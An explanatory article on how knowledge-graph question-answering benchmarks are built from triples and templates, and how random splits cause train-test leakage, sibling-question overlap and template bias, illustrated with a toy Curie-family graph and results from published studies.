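# Question-answering benchmarks generated from knowledge graphs with templates: train-test leakage, head-entity splits and template bias

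## What is a knowledge-graph question-answering benchmark?

A knowledge-graph question-answering benchmark is a set of questions in ordinary language whose answers come from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are entities (people, places, books, companies) and the labelled links between them are relations, such as "place of birth" or "spouse". Researchers count how many questions a computer system answers correctly to measure how well it can find, remember or combine facts.

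Most of the questions come from three public graphs, DBpedia, Wikidata and Freebase. *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Linjordet, 2022) lists them as the largest and most widely used graphs that cover more than one subject. Freebase has closed and its contents have moved to Wikidata, but research groups still run private copies because several popular benchmarks depend on it.

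### A toy graph

A single fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Many papers call the head the subject and the tail the object. If E is the set of entities and R the set of relations, the graph G is a set of such triples, G ⊆ E × R × E. The fuller definition by Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, also allows a tail to be a plain value, such as a date, and separates the facts from the schema, which lays down what classes and relations exist. Ten triples about four people are enough to show how the parts fit together:

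| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | place of birth | Warsaw |
| Marie Curie | spouse | Pierre Curie |
| Pierre Curie | place of birth | Paris |
| Pierre Curie | spouse | Marie Curie |
| Irène Joliot-Curie | place of birth | Paris |
| Irène Joliot-Curie | mother | Marie Curie |
| Irène Joliot-Curie | spouse | Frédéric Joliot-Curie |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | place of birth | Paris |
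| Warsaw | country | Poland |
| Paris | country | France |

The triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) yields the question "What is the place of birth of Marie Curie?" The head entity, Marie Curie, appears in the question, and the tail entity, Warsaw, is the answer. Answering the question takes one hop, which means following one link in the graph.

Warsaw is the tail of one triple and the head of another, so links can form a path. The relation "mother" leads from Irène Joliot-Curie to Marie Curie, "place of birth" leads from Marie Curie to Warsaw, and "country" leads from Warsaw to Poland. The matching question, "What is the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie?", has a path length of three hops. Marie Curie and Warsaw are its bridge entities because they lie on the path between the named entity and the answer but do not appear in the question.

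Path length depends on both the question and how the graph stores its facts. Freebase records a fact that involves more than two entities, such as a marriage with its dates, through an extra node in the middle, which turns one link into two. When Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) removed these middle nodes in *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, the share of questions in an existing benchmark that a single fact could answer rose from around 65% to 86%.

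### Training, validation and test sets

Most systems in this field learn from examples, so benchmark builders divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. Developers train a system on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train, and keep the test set aside until the end to estimate how well the system answers questions it has not seen.

Benchmark designers can define "unseen" test questions in different ways. Bordes and colleagues split their questions at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. In this question-level split, every test question is new, but the training set may contain other questions about the same head entity. A head-entity split puts all questions about one head entity in the same set.

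Jiang and Usbeck instead sort test questions by three levels of generalisation, which they restate from earlier work. At the lowest level, called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), the relations in a test question have already occurred together in training. A compositional question combines familiar relations in a new way, for example "place of birth" and "country" when training had them only in separate questions. A zero-shot question contains at least one relation, class or operation (such as counting) that was absent from training. Jiang and Usbeck sort questions only by these relations, classes and operations. They do not check whether an entity, or a fact about it, appeared in training, so at any of the three levels one question about Marie Curie can be in the training set and another in the test set.

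### Scoring

The gold answer is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. It comes from the graph, which may be incomplete or out of date. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) illustrates its method with a three-hop question that asks where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born. The gold answer is Bordères, the birthplace of François Bayrou. Bayrou had left office in September 2025, before the paper appeared, so a system with more recent information would be marked wrong.

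Exact match is the share of questions for which the system's answer is identical to the gold answer, usually ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. Hits@1 is the share for which the system's top-ranked answer is among the gold answers. The two agree when each question has one gold answer and the system gives one reply, but they can differ when a question has several gold answers. If a question asks for Marie Curie's two daughters, a system that names only Irène scores on Hits@1 but not on exact match. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, report "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)" as a single measure. Linjordet doubts that ranked-list scores suit the task, because a person who asks a factual question wants one definite answer, not a list.

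Exact match takes little compute and never accepts a wrong string, but it can reject many correct answers. For example, it marks "the city of Warsaw" wrong when the gold answer is "Warsaw". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Inside-Out*, using questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled a thousand answers per question from each of three language models and checked a portion by hand. Exact match recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. Another language model, prompted to compare each answer with the gold answer step by step, recognised nearly all of them, though about 9% of the manufacturer answers it accepted were wrong. Random sampling produces odd phrasings more often than taking a model's single best answer, so the loss is probably smaller in ordinary use. It is still large enough that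 percentages from studies with different scoring rules are not directly comparable.

SimpleQuestions, a benchmark that Bordes and colleagues built from Freebase, uses a different scoring convention. A system gets credit for naming both the right head entity and the right relation, rather than the tail entity they lead to.

### Where a system gets its answers

The same question can be given to four kinds of system, which draw their answers from different sources. A train-test split that is fair to one kind may be meaningless for another.

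**Systems that search the graph.** Some systems translate the question into a formal database query and run it. Others follow links through the graph one at a time, as the model of Sun and colleagues does. That model receives the question and the identifiers of the entities it names, and uses a single tool that returns the triples around a given entity. For the question about Irène Joliot-Curie's mother, it would fetch the triples around Irène, pick out Marie Curie, fetch the triples around her, and so on until it reached Poland. On three Freebase benchmarks (WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA), the trained system scored 91.7%, 88.7% and 90.0%. The same underlying model without the graph scored at most 62.2%, 42.0% and 28.8%.

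That gap reflects training as well as access to the graph, because the searching version had also trained on questions from each benchmark. With the search tool but without that training, the model scored only about 50% on WebQSP, less than it scored from memory, so much of what the system learned was how to search. The system is meant to look up the facts behind the test questions in the graph, so doing so isn't cheating. A useful split for such a system withholds relations, combinations of relations or ways of asking from the training data.

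Some language models answer from memory, with only the question as input. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this task "closed-book question answering". The model has to rely on its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Most of its knowledge comes from the huge body of text on which its developers first trained it, which the benchmark's builder doesn't control. If researchers then train the model further on the benchmark's questions, as in the 2020 work, a correct answer on the test set may come from either the original text or the benchmark's training set.

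A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Gekhman and colleagues trained one on 2,000 questions to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, to find out whether models hold facts that they fail to express. In 9% of their test questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in a thousand attempts. If the probe's training questions had included the test facts or closely related ones, the probe could have learned the test facts itself, and its score would be weak evidence of what the language model knows. The facts used to train a probe therefore need to be strictly separated from those used to test it.

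**Models trained to absorb new facts.** Dhankhar and colleagues study a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes written facts and generates a small add-on for a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The model is then tested on questions without access to the collection of facts. A study of this kind can test whether the model retained the facts it was given. In that case, the tested facts must appear in the training material, and the builder holds out only the finished questions with their answers. A study can also test whether the system handles entities and relations outside its training, which requires new facts in the test set. Both aims are reasonable, but they require incompatible splits.

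### From human-written questions to templates

Early benchmarks were small and relied on people to write the questions or supply the answers. The first two in Linjordet's chronology, both from 2013, have 917 and 5,810 questions. SimpleQuestions, from 2015, was much larger, with 108,442 questions, each written by an English-speaking annotator for one Freebase triple.

Bordes and colleagues tried to make the questions varied. They dropped any combination of head entity and relation with more than ten tail entities, to avoid questions like "Name a person who is an actor?", and sampled common relations less often than their frequency would suggest. They asked annotators to vary their wording as much as possible when similar facts came up, and let them skip unfamiliar facts so that they would not fall back on stock phrases. Still, the 108,442 questions cover only a small fraction of a graph with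 more than ten million facts. To teach their system about the remaining entities, Bordes and colleagues automatically generated an additional training question for each fact.

Human wording also made some questions ambiguous. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, give the example "who wrote gulliver's travels?", which could refer to the book, a television series or either of two films, though the benchmark accepts only one of them. They found more than one valid reading for 33.9% of the questions they examined. They estimated the highest attainable score at 83.4%, after allowing for lucky guesses and for questions that don't mention their head entity. Their own system, built from standard components, scored 78.1%, or 91.5% when they accepted any valid reading. The annotators had seen only the triple they were given, so they could hardly have known what else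 in Freebase had the same name.

A template is a question pattern tied to a relation or a sequence of relations, with a slot for the head entity, such as "What is the place of birth of [X]?" The main advantage of templates is scale. Relations are few compared with entities, and *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) describes writing one pattern per relation by hand as quick, since its graphs had at most 470 relations. DBNQA, a benchmark that Linjordet examines closely, used templates to expand a few thousand existing questions to 894,499. Dhankhar and colleagues generated about ten million questions for each path length from one to four hops, then filtered these down to 1.25 million training examples. Jiang and Usbeck consider new human annotation too expensive for smaller research groups.

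Templates also give the builder a known answer, because each question is generated from a triple that contains the answer as its tail entity. Dhankhar and colleagues keep only relations that allow one tail entity per head entity, such as a person's place of birth, and exclude those that allow several, such as a person's children. This avoids questions with several correct answers, but entity names can still be ambiguous. A template filled with "Gulliver's Travels" is as unclear about which work it means as the annotator's question was. Finally, the builder can set the exact number of hops and use it to control difficulty, assuming that a longer path requires more reasoning.

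Critics of these benchmarks use three terms for the problems that the same regularity causes. Leakage is information in the training set that helps with test questions in a way the test's builders did not mean to reward. For example, a training question about Pierre Curie's spouse gives away the answer to a test question about Marie Curie's. A shortcut is a rule that produces the right answer on the benchmark without the intended reasoning. For example, answering "Paris" to every question about a place of birth is correct for three of the four people in the toy graph. Template bias is the distortion of scores caused by the regular wording and the choice of relations in template questions.

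## How is a question produced from a triple?

In the simplest benchmarks, a short program generates questions from triples with little manual work. Tran and Takasu (2025), in *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, used a graph of papers from twenty computer science conferences with only five relations: where an author works, who wrote a paper, which field a paper belongs to, which papers it cites and where it appeared. They wrote two templates for each relation, one per direction, for a total of ten. "Where does this author work?" asks for the tail of a triple, and "Who works at this organization?" asks for its head. The program replaces "this author" or "this organization" with the real name. Every triple gives two questions, so 48,213 training triples become 96,426 training questions.

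Before and after filling in the template, most builders also select relations and entities, remove duplicates and questions with several valid answers, and often reword the result. Dhankhar and colleagues used most of these steps to build MegaWikiQA, the benchmark for their hypernetwork study, from Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 22 million triples.

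### Choosing relations and entities

Many triples make poor questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses a hand-kept list to exclude relations that Wikidata has for internal administration, such as "URI template". *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also drops vague relations, such as "different from", and any triple whose head and tail share words, since the question would then contain part of its answer. *LC-QuAD 2.0* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues) has a separate list of permitted relations for each type of question, because some combinations make no sense, such as a counting question about places of birth.

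The choice of entities determines which questions the final score averages over. Dubey and colleagues started from Wikipedia's list of vital articles on all subjects, because picking entities by popularity would have produced too many people. Joo and colleagues grouped entities by page views into a top 10%, a middle 40% and a bottom 10%, dropped the rest, and allowed at most 300 triples per relation. They then kept a triple only if a Wikipedia sentence expressing it appeared word for word in the training text of OLMo2, a language model whose training data is public. This left 1,303 of 3,254 triples. A wrong answer from OLMo2 is therefore more likely to reflect a failure of recall than a fact missing from its training data, though the check favours facts that fit into one plain sentence.

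Dhankhar and colleagues started from every triple in Wikidata5M and later balanced the questions by subject area and number of hops. They describe no limit per relation, so a relation with many triples can supply a large share of the questions.

### One answer or several

Builders who score by exact match usually want each question to have a single gold answer. Joo and colleagues explain that if a question has several valid answers, a model that prefers one other than the gold answer looks the same as a model that lacks the fact.

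Dhankhar and colleagues apply their rule of one tail per head to whole relations, while *ViSR-KGC* (2026) filters single queries. It keeps a query of the form (head, relation, ?) or (?, relation, tail) only if exactly one entity in the dataset fits. On the Curie graph, filtering by relation removes every spouse question because some people marry more than once, but filtering by query keeps "Who is the spouse of Marie Curie?" because she has one recorded spouse.

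With the stricter method, the builder doesn't have to check that a multi-hop question has at most one answer. If each relation r₁, …, rₖ gives every head at most one tail, then the chain rₖ(…r₂(r₁(s))…) also has at most one value. A builder who filters queries instead has to run the whole chain and count the results, as *LiveSearchBench* does. This takes more computation but keeps some good questions that the stricter method would discard. For example, "In which country were Marie Curie's daughters born?" has two bridge entities at the first hop but only one answer, because both daughters were born in Paris.

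Neither method handles time well. MegaWikiQA includes a question about the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country, and its answer became outdated when François Bayrou left office. France has one head of government at a time but has had dozens, so the answer depends on the date. Her country also depends on the date, since Curie was born a subject of the Russian Empire and became French when she married.

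In *Theseus in the Graph*, Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an older benchmark whose facts dated from mid-2022. They downloaded a fresh graph in early 2025 and decided not to restore the old triples, because mixing old and new ones could give one country two heads of state. *LiveSearchBench* compares dated snapshots of the graph and builds its questions from recent facts, which also go out of date.

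The alternative to filtering is to record every valid answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) stores a head, a relation and the full set of tails, for example all laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hernandez and colleagues publish single-answer and multi-answer versions of their benchmark, and accept any valid answer in the second. The set of valid answers can grow with each hop. Their question about the headquarters of the organisation that employed the founder of Apple has three gold answers (Cupertino, Palo Alto and Emeryville), because Apple had more than one founder and the founders had several employers.

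Tran and Takasu also keep relations with many answers. Their systems rank all candidate entities. Before finding the rank of a gold answer, Tran and Takasu remove the other known answers from the list so that these cannot push it down.

### From template to question

Each chosen relation needs a template. Dhankhar and colleagues tried over 400 candidate patterns on sample triples and chose the most suitable one for each of the 822 relations. In *DrKGC*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the templates. They gave it a relation's name, its description and a few sample triples, and it wrote one question for each direction.

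The template list for a graph of English word meanings includes two very similar questions. For the relation "similar to", the model wrote "What is similar to {}?", and for "also see", it wrote "What is additionally relevant or similar to {}?". The relations have different gold answers, but a reader could hardly tell from the questions which relation is meant.

The program then puts the head entity's name into the slot and records the tail's name as the gold answer. An entity's identifier is unique in the graph, but its name may not be. Wikidata has separate entries for London in England and London in Canada, and the question "What is the country of London?" fits both. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes entities that share a name. Hernandez and colleagues keep both Londons, which is fair to their systems because each receives the starting entity's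 identifier along with the question, whereas a language model that sees only the text would have to guess which London is meant.

Using only one entity name and one wording to ask about each triple can also underestimate a model's knowledge. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* therefore uses two templates per relation and adds alternative entity names from Wikipedia redirects, producing 61,120 questions from 14,672 triples.

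### Reverse questions and duplicates

A reverse question asks for the head of a triple and names the tail. It doubles the size of a benchmark at almost no cost, but a relation with one answer in the forward direction often has many in reverse. Five triples from the Curie graph give these pairs:

| Triple | Forward question (gold answer) | Reverse question (gold answer) |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | Who was born in Warsaw? (Marie Curie) |
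| (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Paris) | What is the place of birth of Pierre Curie? (Paris) | Who was born in Paris? (Pierre Curie) |
| (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) | Who is the spouse of Marie Curie? (Pierre Curie) | Who is the spouse of Pierre Curie? (Marie Curie) |
| (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie) | Who is the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Marie Curie) | Who is the child of Marie Curie? (Irène Joliot-Curie) |
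| (Warsaw, country, Poland) | What is the country of Warsaw? (Poland) | Which city is in Poland? (Warsaw) |

The ten triples in the graph yield twenty questions, one forward and one reverse for each triple. The graph stores the Curies' marriage in both directions, so two of the reverse questions repeat forward ones, and removing them leaves eighteen. "Who was born in Paris?" appears three times, each time with a different gold answer, and a filter on queries deletes all three. Of the fifteen questions that remain, ten are forward and five are reverse.

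Four of those five are bad questions that pass the filter only because the graph is so small. Warsaw has more than one native, Poland and France have more than one city each, and Marie Curie had a second daughter, Ève. Only the question about Frédéric Joliot-Curie's spouse has a single answer in the world as well as in the graph. Real graphs have the same gaps on a larger scale, so counting the answers in the graph cannot prove that a question has only one. This is a good reason to add a second check, as Joo and colleagues do. After querying Wikidata, they also have a language model judge whether a triple allows several answers.

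Tran and Takasu's results show how much the direction can matter. Their best system, which represents entities and relations as vectors, ranked a correct employer first for 56% of authors, but a correct employee first for only 22% of organisations. It ranked a correct answer first 54% of the time when predicting a paper's conference, but only 8% of the time when predicting a conference's papers. Part of this gap comes from the number of candidates. The system chose only among entities of the right type, and the graph has about 5,000 papers but only twenty conferences, so a random guess at the conference is right 5% of the time. An average over both directions would hide the difference. The English wording did not affect these scores, because the system received incomplete triples instead of sentences.

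Reverse questions also complicate the train-test split, because the forward and reverse questions from one triple contain the same fact. Tran and Takasu divided the triples before they generated the questions, which keeps each pair together. Shuffling the questions after generating them can easily put one of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

Hernandez and colleagues found that the older benchmark they rebuilt sometimes paired the same path with different questions. Comparing the wording would have missed these duplicates, so they compared the identifiers along each path.

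### Nesting questions for several hops

MegaWikiQA produces its multi-hop questions with random walks. At each step, the program picks uniformly at random from the triples whose head is the current tail, and it repeats this to build paths of up to four hops. On the Curie graph, a walk could start with (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie). Two triples have Marie Curie as their head, one leading to Warsaw and the other to Pierre Curie, so each has a probability of one half. The walk can then go only to Poland if it reached Warsaw, or to Paris or back to Marie Curie if it reached Pierre Curie.

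The last of these walks would give "Who is the spouse of the spouse of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie?", and the answer would be her mother. Dhankhar and colleagues mention no rule against walks that return to the same person. Hernandez and colleagues, in their benchmark about family relations, keep only paths that never visit the same person twice.

To turn a path into a question, the program uses a recursive function f that builds a noun phrase:

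- f(s) is the name of the starting entity s.
- f(s, r₁, …, rₖ) is "the [rₖ] of" followed by f(s, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁).

For the path to Poland, the generator starts with "Irène Joliot-Curie" and wraps one relation around the phrase at each hop: "the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie", then "the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie", then "the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie". It then puts "What is" in front, or "Who is" if the answer is a person, and adds a question mark. The relations appear in reverse order, with the last hop first.

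*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) uses the same nesting and has three patterns for each relation. For official languages, these are a question ("What is the official language of [S]?"), a noun phrase for nesting ("the official language of [S]") and a statement that includes the answer. The separate questions can test whether a model knows each fact along a path before it is asked to combine them.

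Nested phrases are always grammatical but soon become unnatural. Hernandez and colleagues instead write templates for whole sequences of relations. For "founded by" followed by "educated at", one of their templates is "What educational institution did the founder of [X] attend?", which a person might really ask. This method can require far more templates. Nesting needs only one phrase for each of MegaWikiQA's 822 relations, while two-hop sequences of those relations could in principle number 675,684. Nesting let Dhankhar and colleagues generate about ten million examples for each number of hops, but it also means that nearly all of them follow the same sentence plan.

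### Rewording

To make up for this regularity, builders reword the questions using people, language models or further templates. Language models are the cheapest option for large numbers of questions, but Hernandez and colleagues gave them up after a trial because the paraphrases sometimes changed "John" to "John the Baptist" or left out part of a relation, so the gold answer no longer fitted the question. They decided to use only templates that a person had checked.

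Two benchmarks show that a system trained on a single wording can fail when questions are reworded. In the family benchmark, every training question has the form "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?", and the reworded test includes forms such as "Who is Penelope's husband's son's nephew?". MINERVA, a graph-walking system, answered 94% of the questions correctly in the original form and 20% in the reworded form. In the other benchmark, which has at least three templates for each sequence of relations, its accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% on reworded questions.

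The second result is weaker evidence of flexibility than it looks, because Hernandez and colleagues drew the main wording for each path at random from that path's templates. A wording that was new for one test question was therefore probably the main wording for other training questions.

### How MegaWikiQA tests its models

Dhankhar and colleagues test on four sets of 10,000 questions. The first set covers the same subject areas as the training data but shares no triple with it. A correct answer must therefore come from what the underlying language model had learned before this training, from facts supplied to the hypernetwork, or from patterns that hold across many triples.

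The other three sets use questions from philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which the researchers left out of training. One keeps the template wording, one has questions reworded by the language model GPT-4.1, and one gives four answer options. The three wrong options are random entities from the whole collection, so many will be of the wrong kind, such as a village when the question asks for a person.

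The paper is inconsistent about how separate the training and test sets are. According to its text, they share no triples, but according to a table of statistics, they also share no entities. The second condition is much harder to meet, because common answers like France occur in almost every subject.

The results are reported as loss, which measures how improbable the gold answer is under the model, so lower is better. The fitted curves have the form L = a·xᵇ, where L is the loss and x is the size of whatever was increased. A more negative exponent b means faster improvement.

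| What grows | Same subjects | New subjects, template wording | New subjects, reworded | New subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.075 |
| Hypernetwork depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 | −0.063 |
| Facts supplied per question | −0.080 | −0.077 | −0.028 | −0.077 |
| Language model, with hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
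| Language model, training a small add-on | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Language model, training all weights | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

Performance on reworded questions improves most slowly in every row. Doubling the hypernetwork's width lowers the loss on new subjects by about 7% when questions use the template wording, but by about 2.5% when they are reworded. The models are evidently learning something tied to the wording, although flawed paraphrases like those Hernandez and colleagues found could explain part of the gap.

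Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks generalise reliably to unseen entities and relations, but the results on the three left-out subjects support this less well than the table suggests. They report in an appendix that the underlying model, before any of their training, already scored about 4.8% higher on those subjects than on the average of the others. They acknowledge that this helps explain why the losses on left-out and familiar subjects are so close, and they consider the reworded and multiple-choice sets the stricter tests.

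### Templates for query shapes and templates from existing questions

LC-QuAD, a benchmark of 5,000 questions about DBpedia, bases its templates on the shape of a database query rather than on a relation. Maheshwari, Dubey and colleagues describe the process in *How to Revert Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs*. The program starts with an answer, such as Berlin, and collects triples within two hops. It discards some at random, along with all relations not on an approved list, and fits the rest into prepared query patterns. One result is a query for the capital of Germany. A matching sentence pattern, with slots for the relation and the entity, turns it into "What is the ⟨capital⟩ of ⟨Germany⟩?".

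A pattern that has to work for any relation often produces ungrammatical questions, so one person corrects and rewords each question, here to "Name the capital of Germany?", and another reviews it. The published dataset, *LC QuAD*, includes both the machine-generated and corrected versions, so readers can compare them. According to *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020), the whole benchmark uses only 38 query shapes.

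LC-QuAD 2.0 has 30,000 questions generated from 22 query patterns. Dubey and colleagues paid online workers to rewrite each machine-generated question in proper English, had workers paraphrase the result, and had others check that the meaning had not changed. Workers can fix a question's grammar more easily than its meaning. For example, one question in the paper asks for a sister city of Kansas City that lies "in the county of Seville Province".

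A third method takes templates from existing questions. DBNQA was built by removing the entity names from questions in LC-QuAD and one smaller collection, then running the corresponding queries to find every other entity that could fill the gap.

| Template tied to | Example | What repeats across questions |
|---|---|---|
| One relation | What is the place of birth of [X]? | The full wording for that relation |
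| A sequence of relations | What educational institution did the founder of [X] attend? | One of several wordings for that sequence |
| A query shape | What is the [relation] of [entity]? | The sentence frame, until people reword it |
| An existing question | A person's question with the entity removed | The person's whole sentence |

Extracted templates sound natural because people wrote or corrected the original questions, but filling them with different names adds no new wording. The two source collections had 5,517 questions in total and DBNQA has 894,499, so each original sentence appears at least 160 times on average with only the names changed.

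## What leaks when questions are divided at random?

A question-level split ignores which triple or entity a question came from. Even if the builder has removed exact duplicates, a test question may have close relatives in the training set. The Curie graph can produce four kinds of overlap:

| Kind of overlap | Training question (gold answer) | Test question (gold answer) | What the training question gives away |
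|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, reworded | Where was Marie Curie born? (Warsaw) | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | The answer |
| Same triple in reverse | Who is the child of Marie Curie? (Irène Joliot-Curie) | Who is the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Marie Curie) | The answer, to a model that has learned how the two questions relate |
| Another fact about the same entity | Who is the spouse of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Frédéric Joliot-Curie) | What is the place of birth of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Paris) | A hint, since a French spouse makes a French birthplace more likely |
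| Shared link inside a longer path | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | What is the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Poland) | One of the three links |

Links shared between the training and test sets count as leakage only if the benchmark is meant to show that the model already knew them or could find them itself. A builder who wants to test whether a model can combine familiar facts will put the individual links in the training set on purpose.

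### How often a test question has a sibling

A sibling is another question about the same head entity. Suppose that every head entity has m questions, and that each question goes into the training set with probability p, independently of the others. A test question then has m − 1 siblings. Each of them misses the training set with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(m − 1). The chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is therefore

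1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

| Training share p | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

A larger test set hardly reduces this leakage. With five questions per entity, even if the builder holds out half of the benchmark, almost 94% of test questions still have another question about the same entity in training.

Real graphs have more facts about some entities than others. Of the ten forward questions from the Curie graph, three are about Irène, two about Marie, two about Pierre, and one each about Frédéric, Warsaw and Paris. With 80% of questions in training, a test question about Irène has a 96% chance of having a sibling in the training set. The chance is 80% for a question about Marie or Pierre and zero for the rest. The average over the ten questions is 61%.

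The same formula gives the chance that a test question has a reworded or reversed copy in training, if m is the number of questions made from one triple. Tran and Takasu avoided reversed copies by dividing their triples before turning them into questions, with about 87% going into training. If they had shuffled single questions and divided them in that proportion, about 87% of the test questions would have had their reverse in training. However, every entity in their test set also appears in the training set by design, because their systems have to learn a vector for each entity.

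### Why a different fact still helps

Training questions about Irène Joliot-Curie might ask for her mother, her employer and her field of work. A model that learns the answers can associate her name with France, the twentieth century and physics. If a test question asks for her citizenship or native language, only a few answers are plausible, even though no training question mentioned either. For example, a system could use the rule that most people in a knowledge graph have the same citizenship as their parents, which is given in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020).

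How much sibling questions matter depends on where a system gets its answers. A system that searches the graph can look up Irène's triples, so training questions about her add little unless researchers have removed some of her facts from the graph. For a hypernetwork, sibling questions matter only if researchers want to show that it can handle new entities. A language model that answers from memory is more affected by them if researchers train it on the benchmark's questions. If they only prompt it, the benchmark's split has no effect on the facts it has learned.

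Siblings matter most for probes, because a probe's score should reflect the language model and not what the probe has learned. If the language model usually gets questions about Irène wrong, a probe that judges answers can learn to recognise her and predict an error every time, without learning any facts about her.

### Reworded questions

People often ask the same question in slightly different words, so this kind of overlap also occurs in benchmarks made without templates. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three benchmarks of questions from search engines and trivia websites: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. All three had random splits and no exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. They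 found a paraphrase with the same answer for 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. These are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
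| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour system only copies the answer to the most similar training question, yet it did as well as BART, a language model trained on the same questions. Since 32.5% of the test questions were repeats, these scores imply that repeats accounted for roughly 83% of BART's correct answers, 69% of T5-11B's and 45% of those from Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look up information.

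The gaps between the columns overstate the effect of leakage, because repeated questions are probably easier for other reasons too. People tend to repeat questions about well-known subjects, and Lewis and colleagues expect fewer common answers, such as countries and public figures, among the questions whose answers are new. The systems also date from 2020, and all except the nearest-neighbour method learned the task from the benchmark's training set, so the percentages don't carry over to a current language model that answers without such training.

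A template benchmark with several wordings per triple will have many more repeats than these three if the builder shuffles individual questions. Saxena, Chakrabarti and Talukdar (2021), in *Question Answering Over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, suspected a similar problem in MetaQA, a multi-hop benchmark with about 400,000 questions. They pointed to a large overlap in entities and paraphrases between its training and test sets, and to the "suspiciously high performance" of simple systems even when part of the graph was missing. Systems that rely on the graph should struggle when the facts they need are missing, so these systems may have learned the answers from the training questions. They may also have correctly inferred the answers, since some of them are designed to predict missing facts from the remaining ones. Saxena and colleagues did not compare scores with and without the overlap, so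 the size of the effect on MetaQA remains unknown. In their own benchmark, they kept all entities except events separate between the training and test sets.

### Reversed and duplicated facts

The clearest evidence on reversed facts comes from link prediction, in which a system receives an incomplete triple, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, ?), and ranks the entities that could complete it. A template question puts the same incomplete triple into words. For years, researchers compared link prediction systems mainly on FB15k, drawn from Freebase, and WN18, drawn from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Both benchmarks used random splits of triples.

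Splitting by triple can put a fact in the training set and its reverse in the test set if the graph stores both, as the Curie graph does with the Curies' marriage. Akrami and colleagues found the reverse of 70.3% of FB15k's test triples in its training set, and 93% for WN18. WN18's training set might contain (cat, hypernym, feline) and its test set (feline, hyponym, cat). A hypernym is a broader term, and a hyponym is a narrower one.

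Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a simple program to test how well a system could score by exploiting this leakage. The program finds pairs of relations in which a triple of one nearly always comes with the reversed triple of the other. For each test triple, it looks for the reverse and returns the matching entity, or guesses at random if there is none. On WN18, it ranked the correct entity first 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the best learned system in the comparison. On FB15k, it scored 65.8% against 69.2%. On FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without the inverse relations, its score fell to 0.7%.

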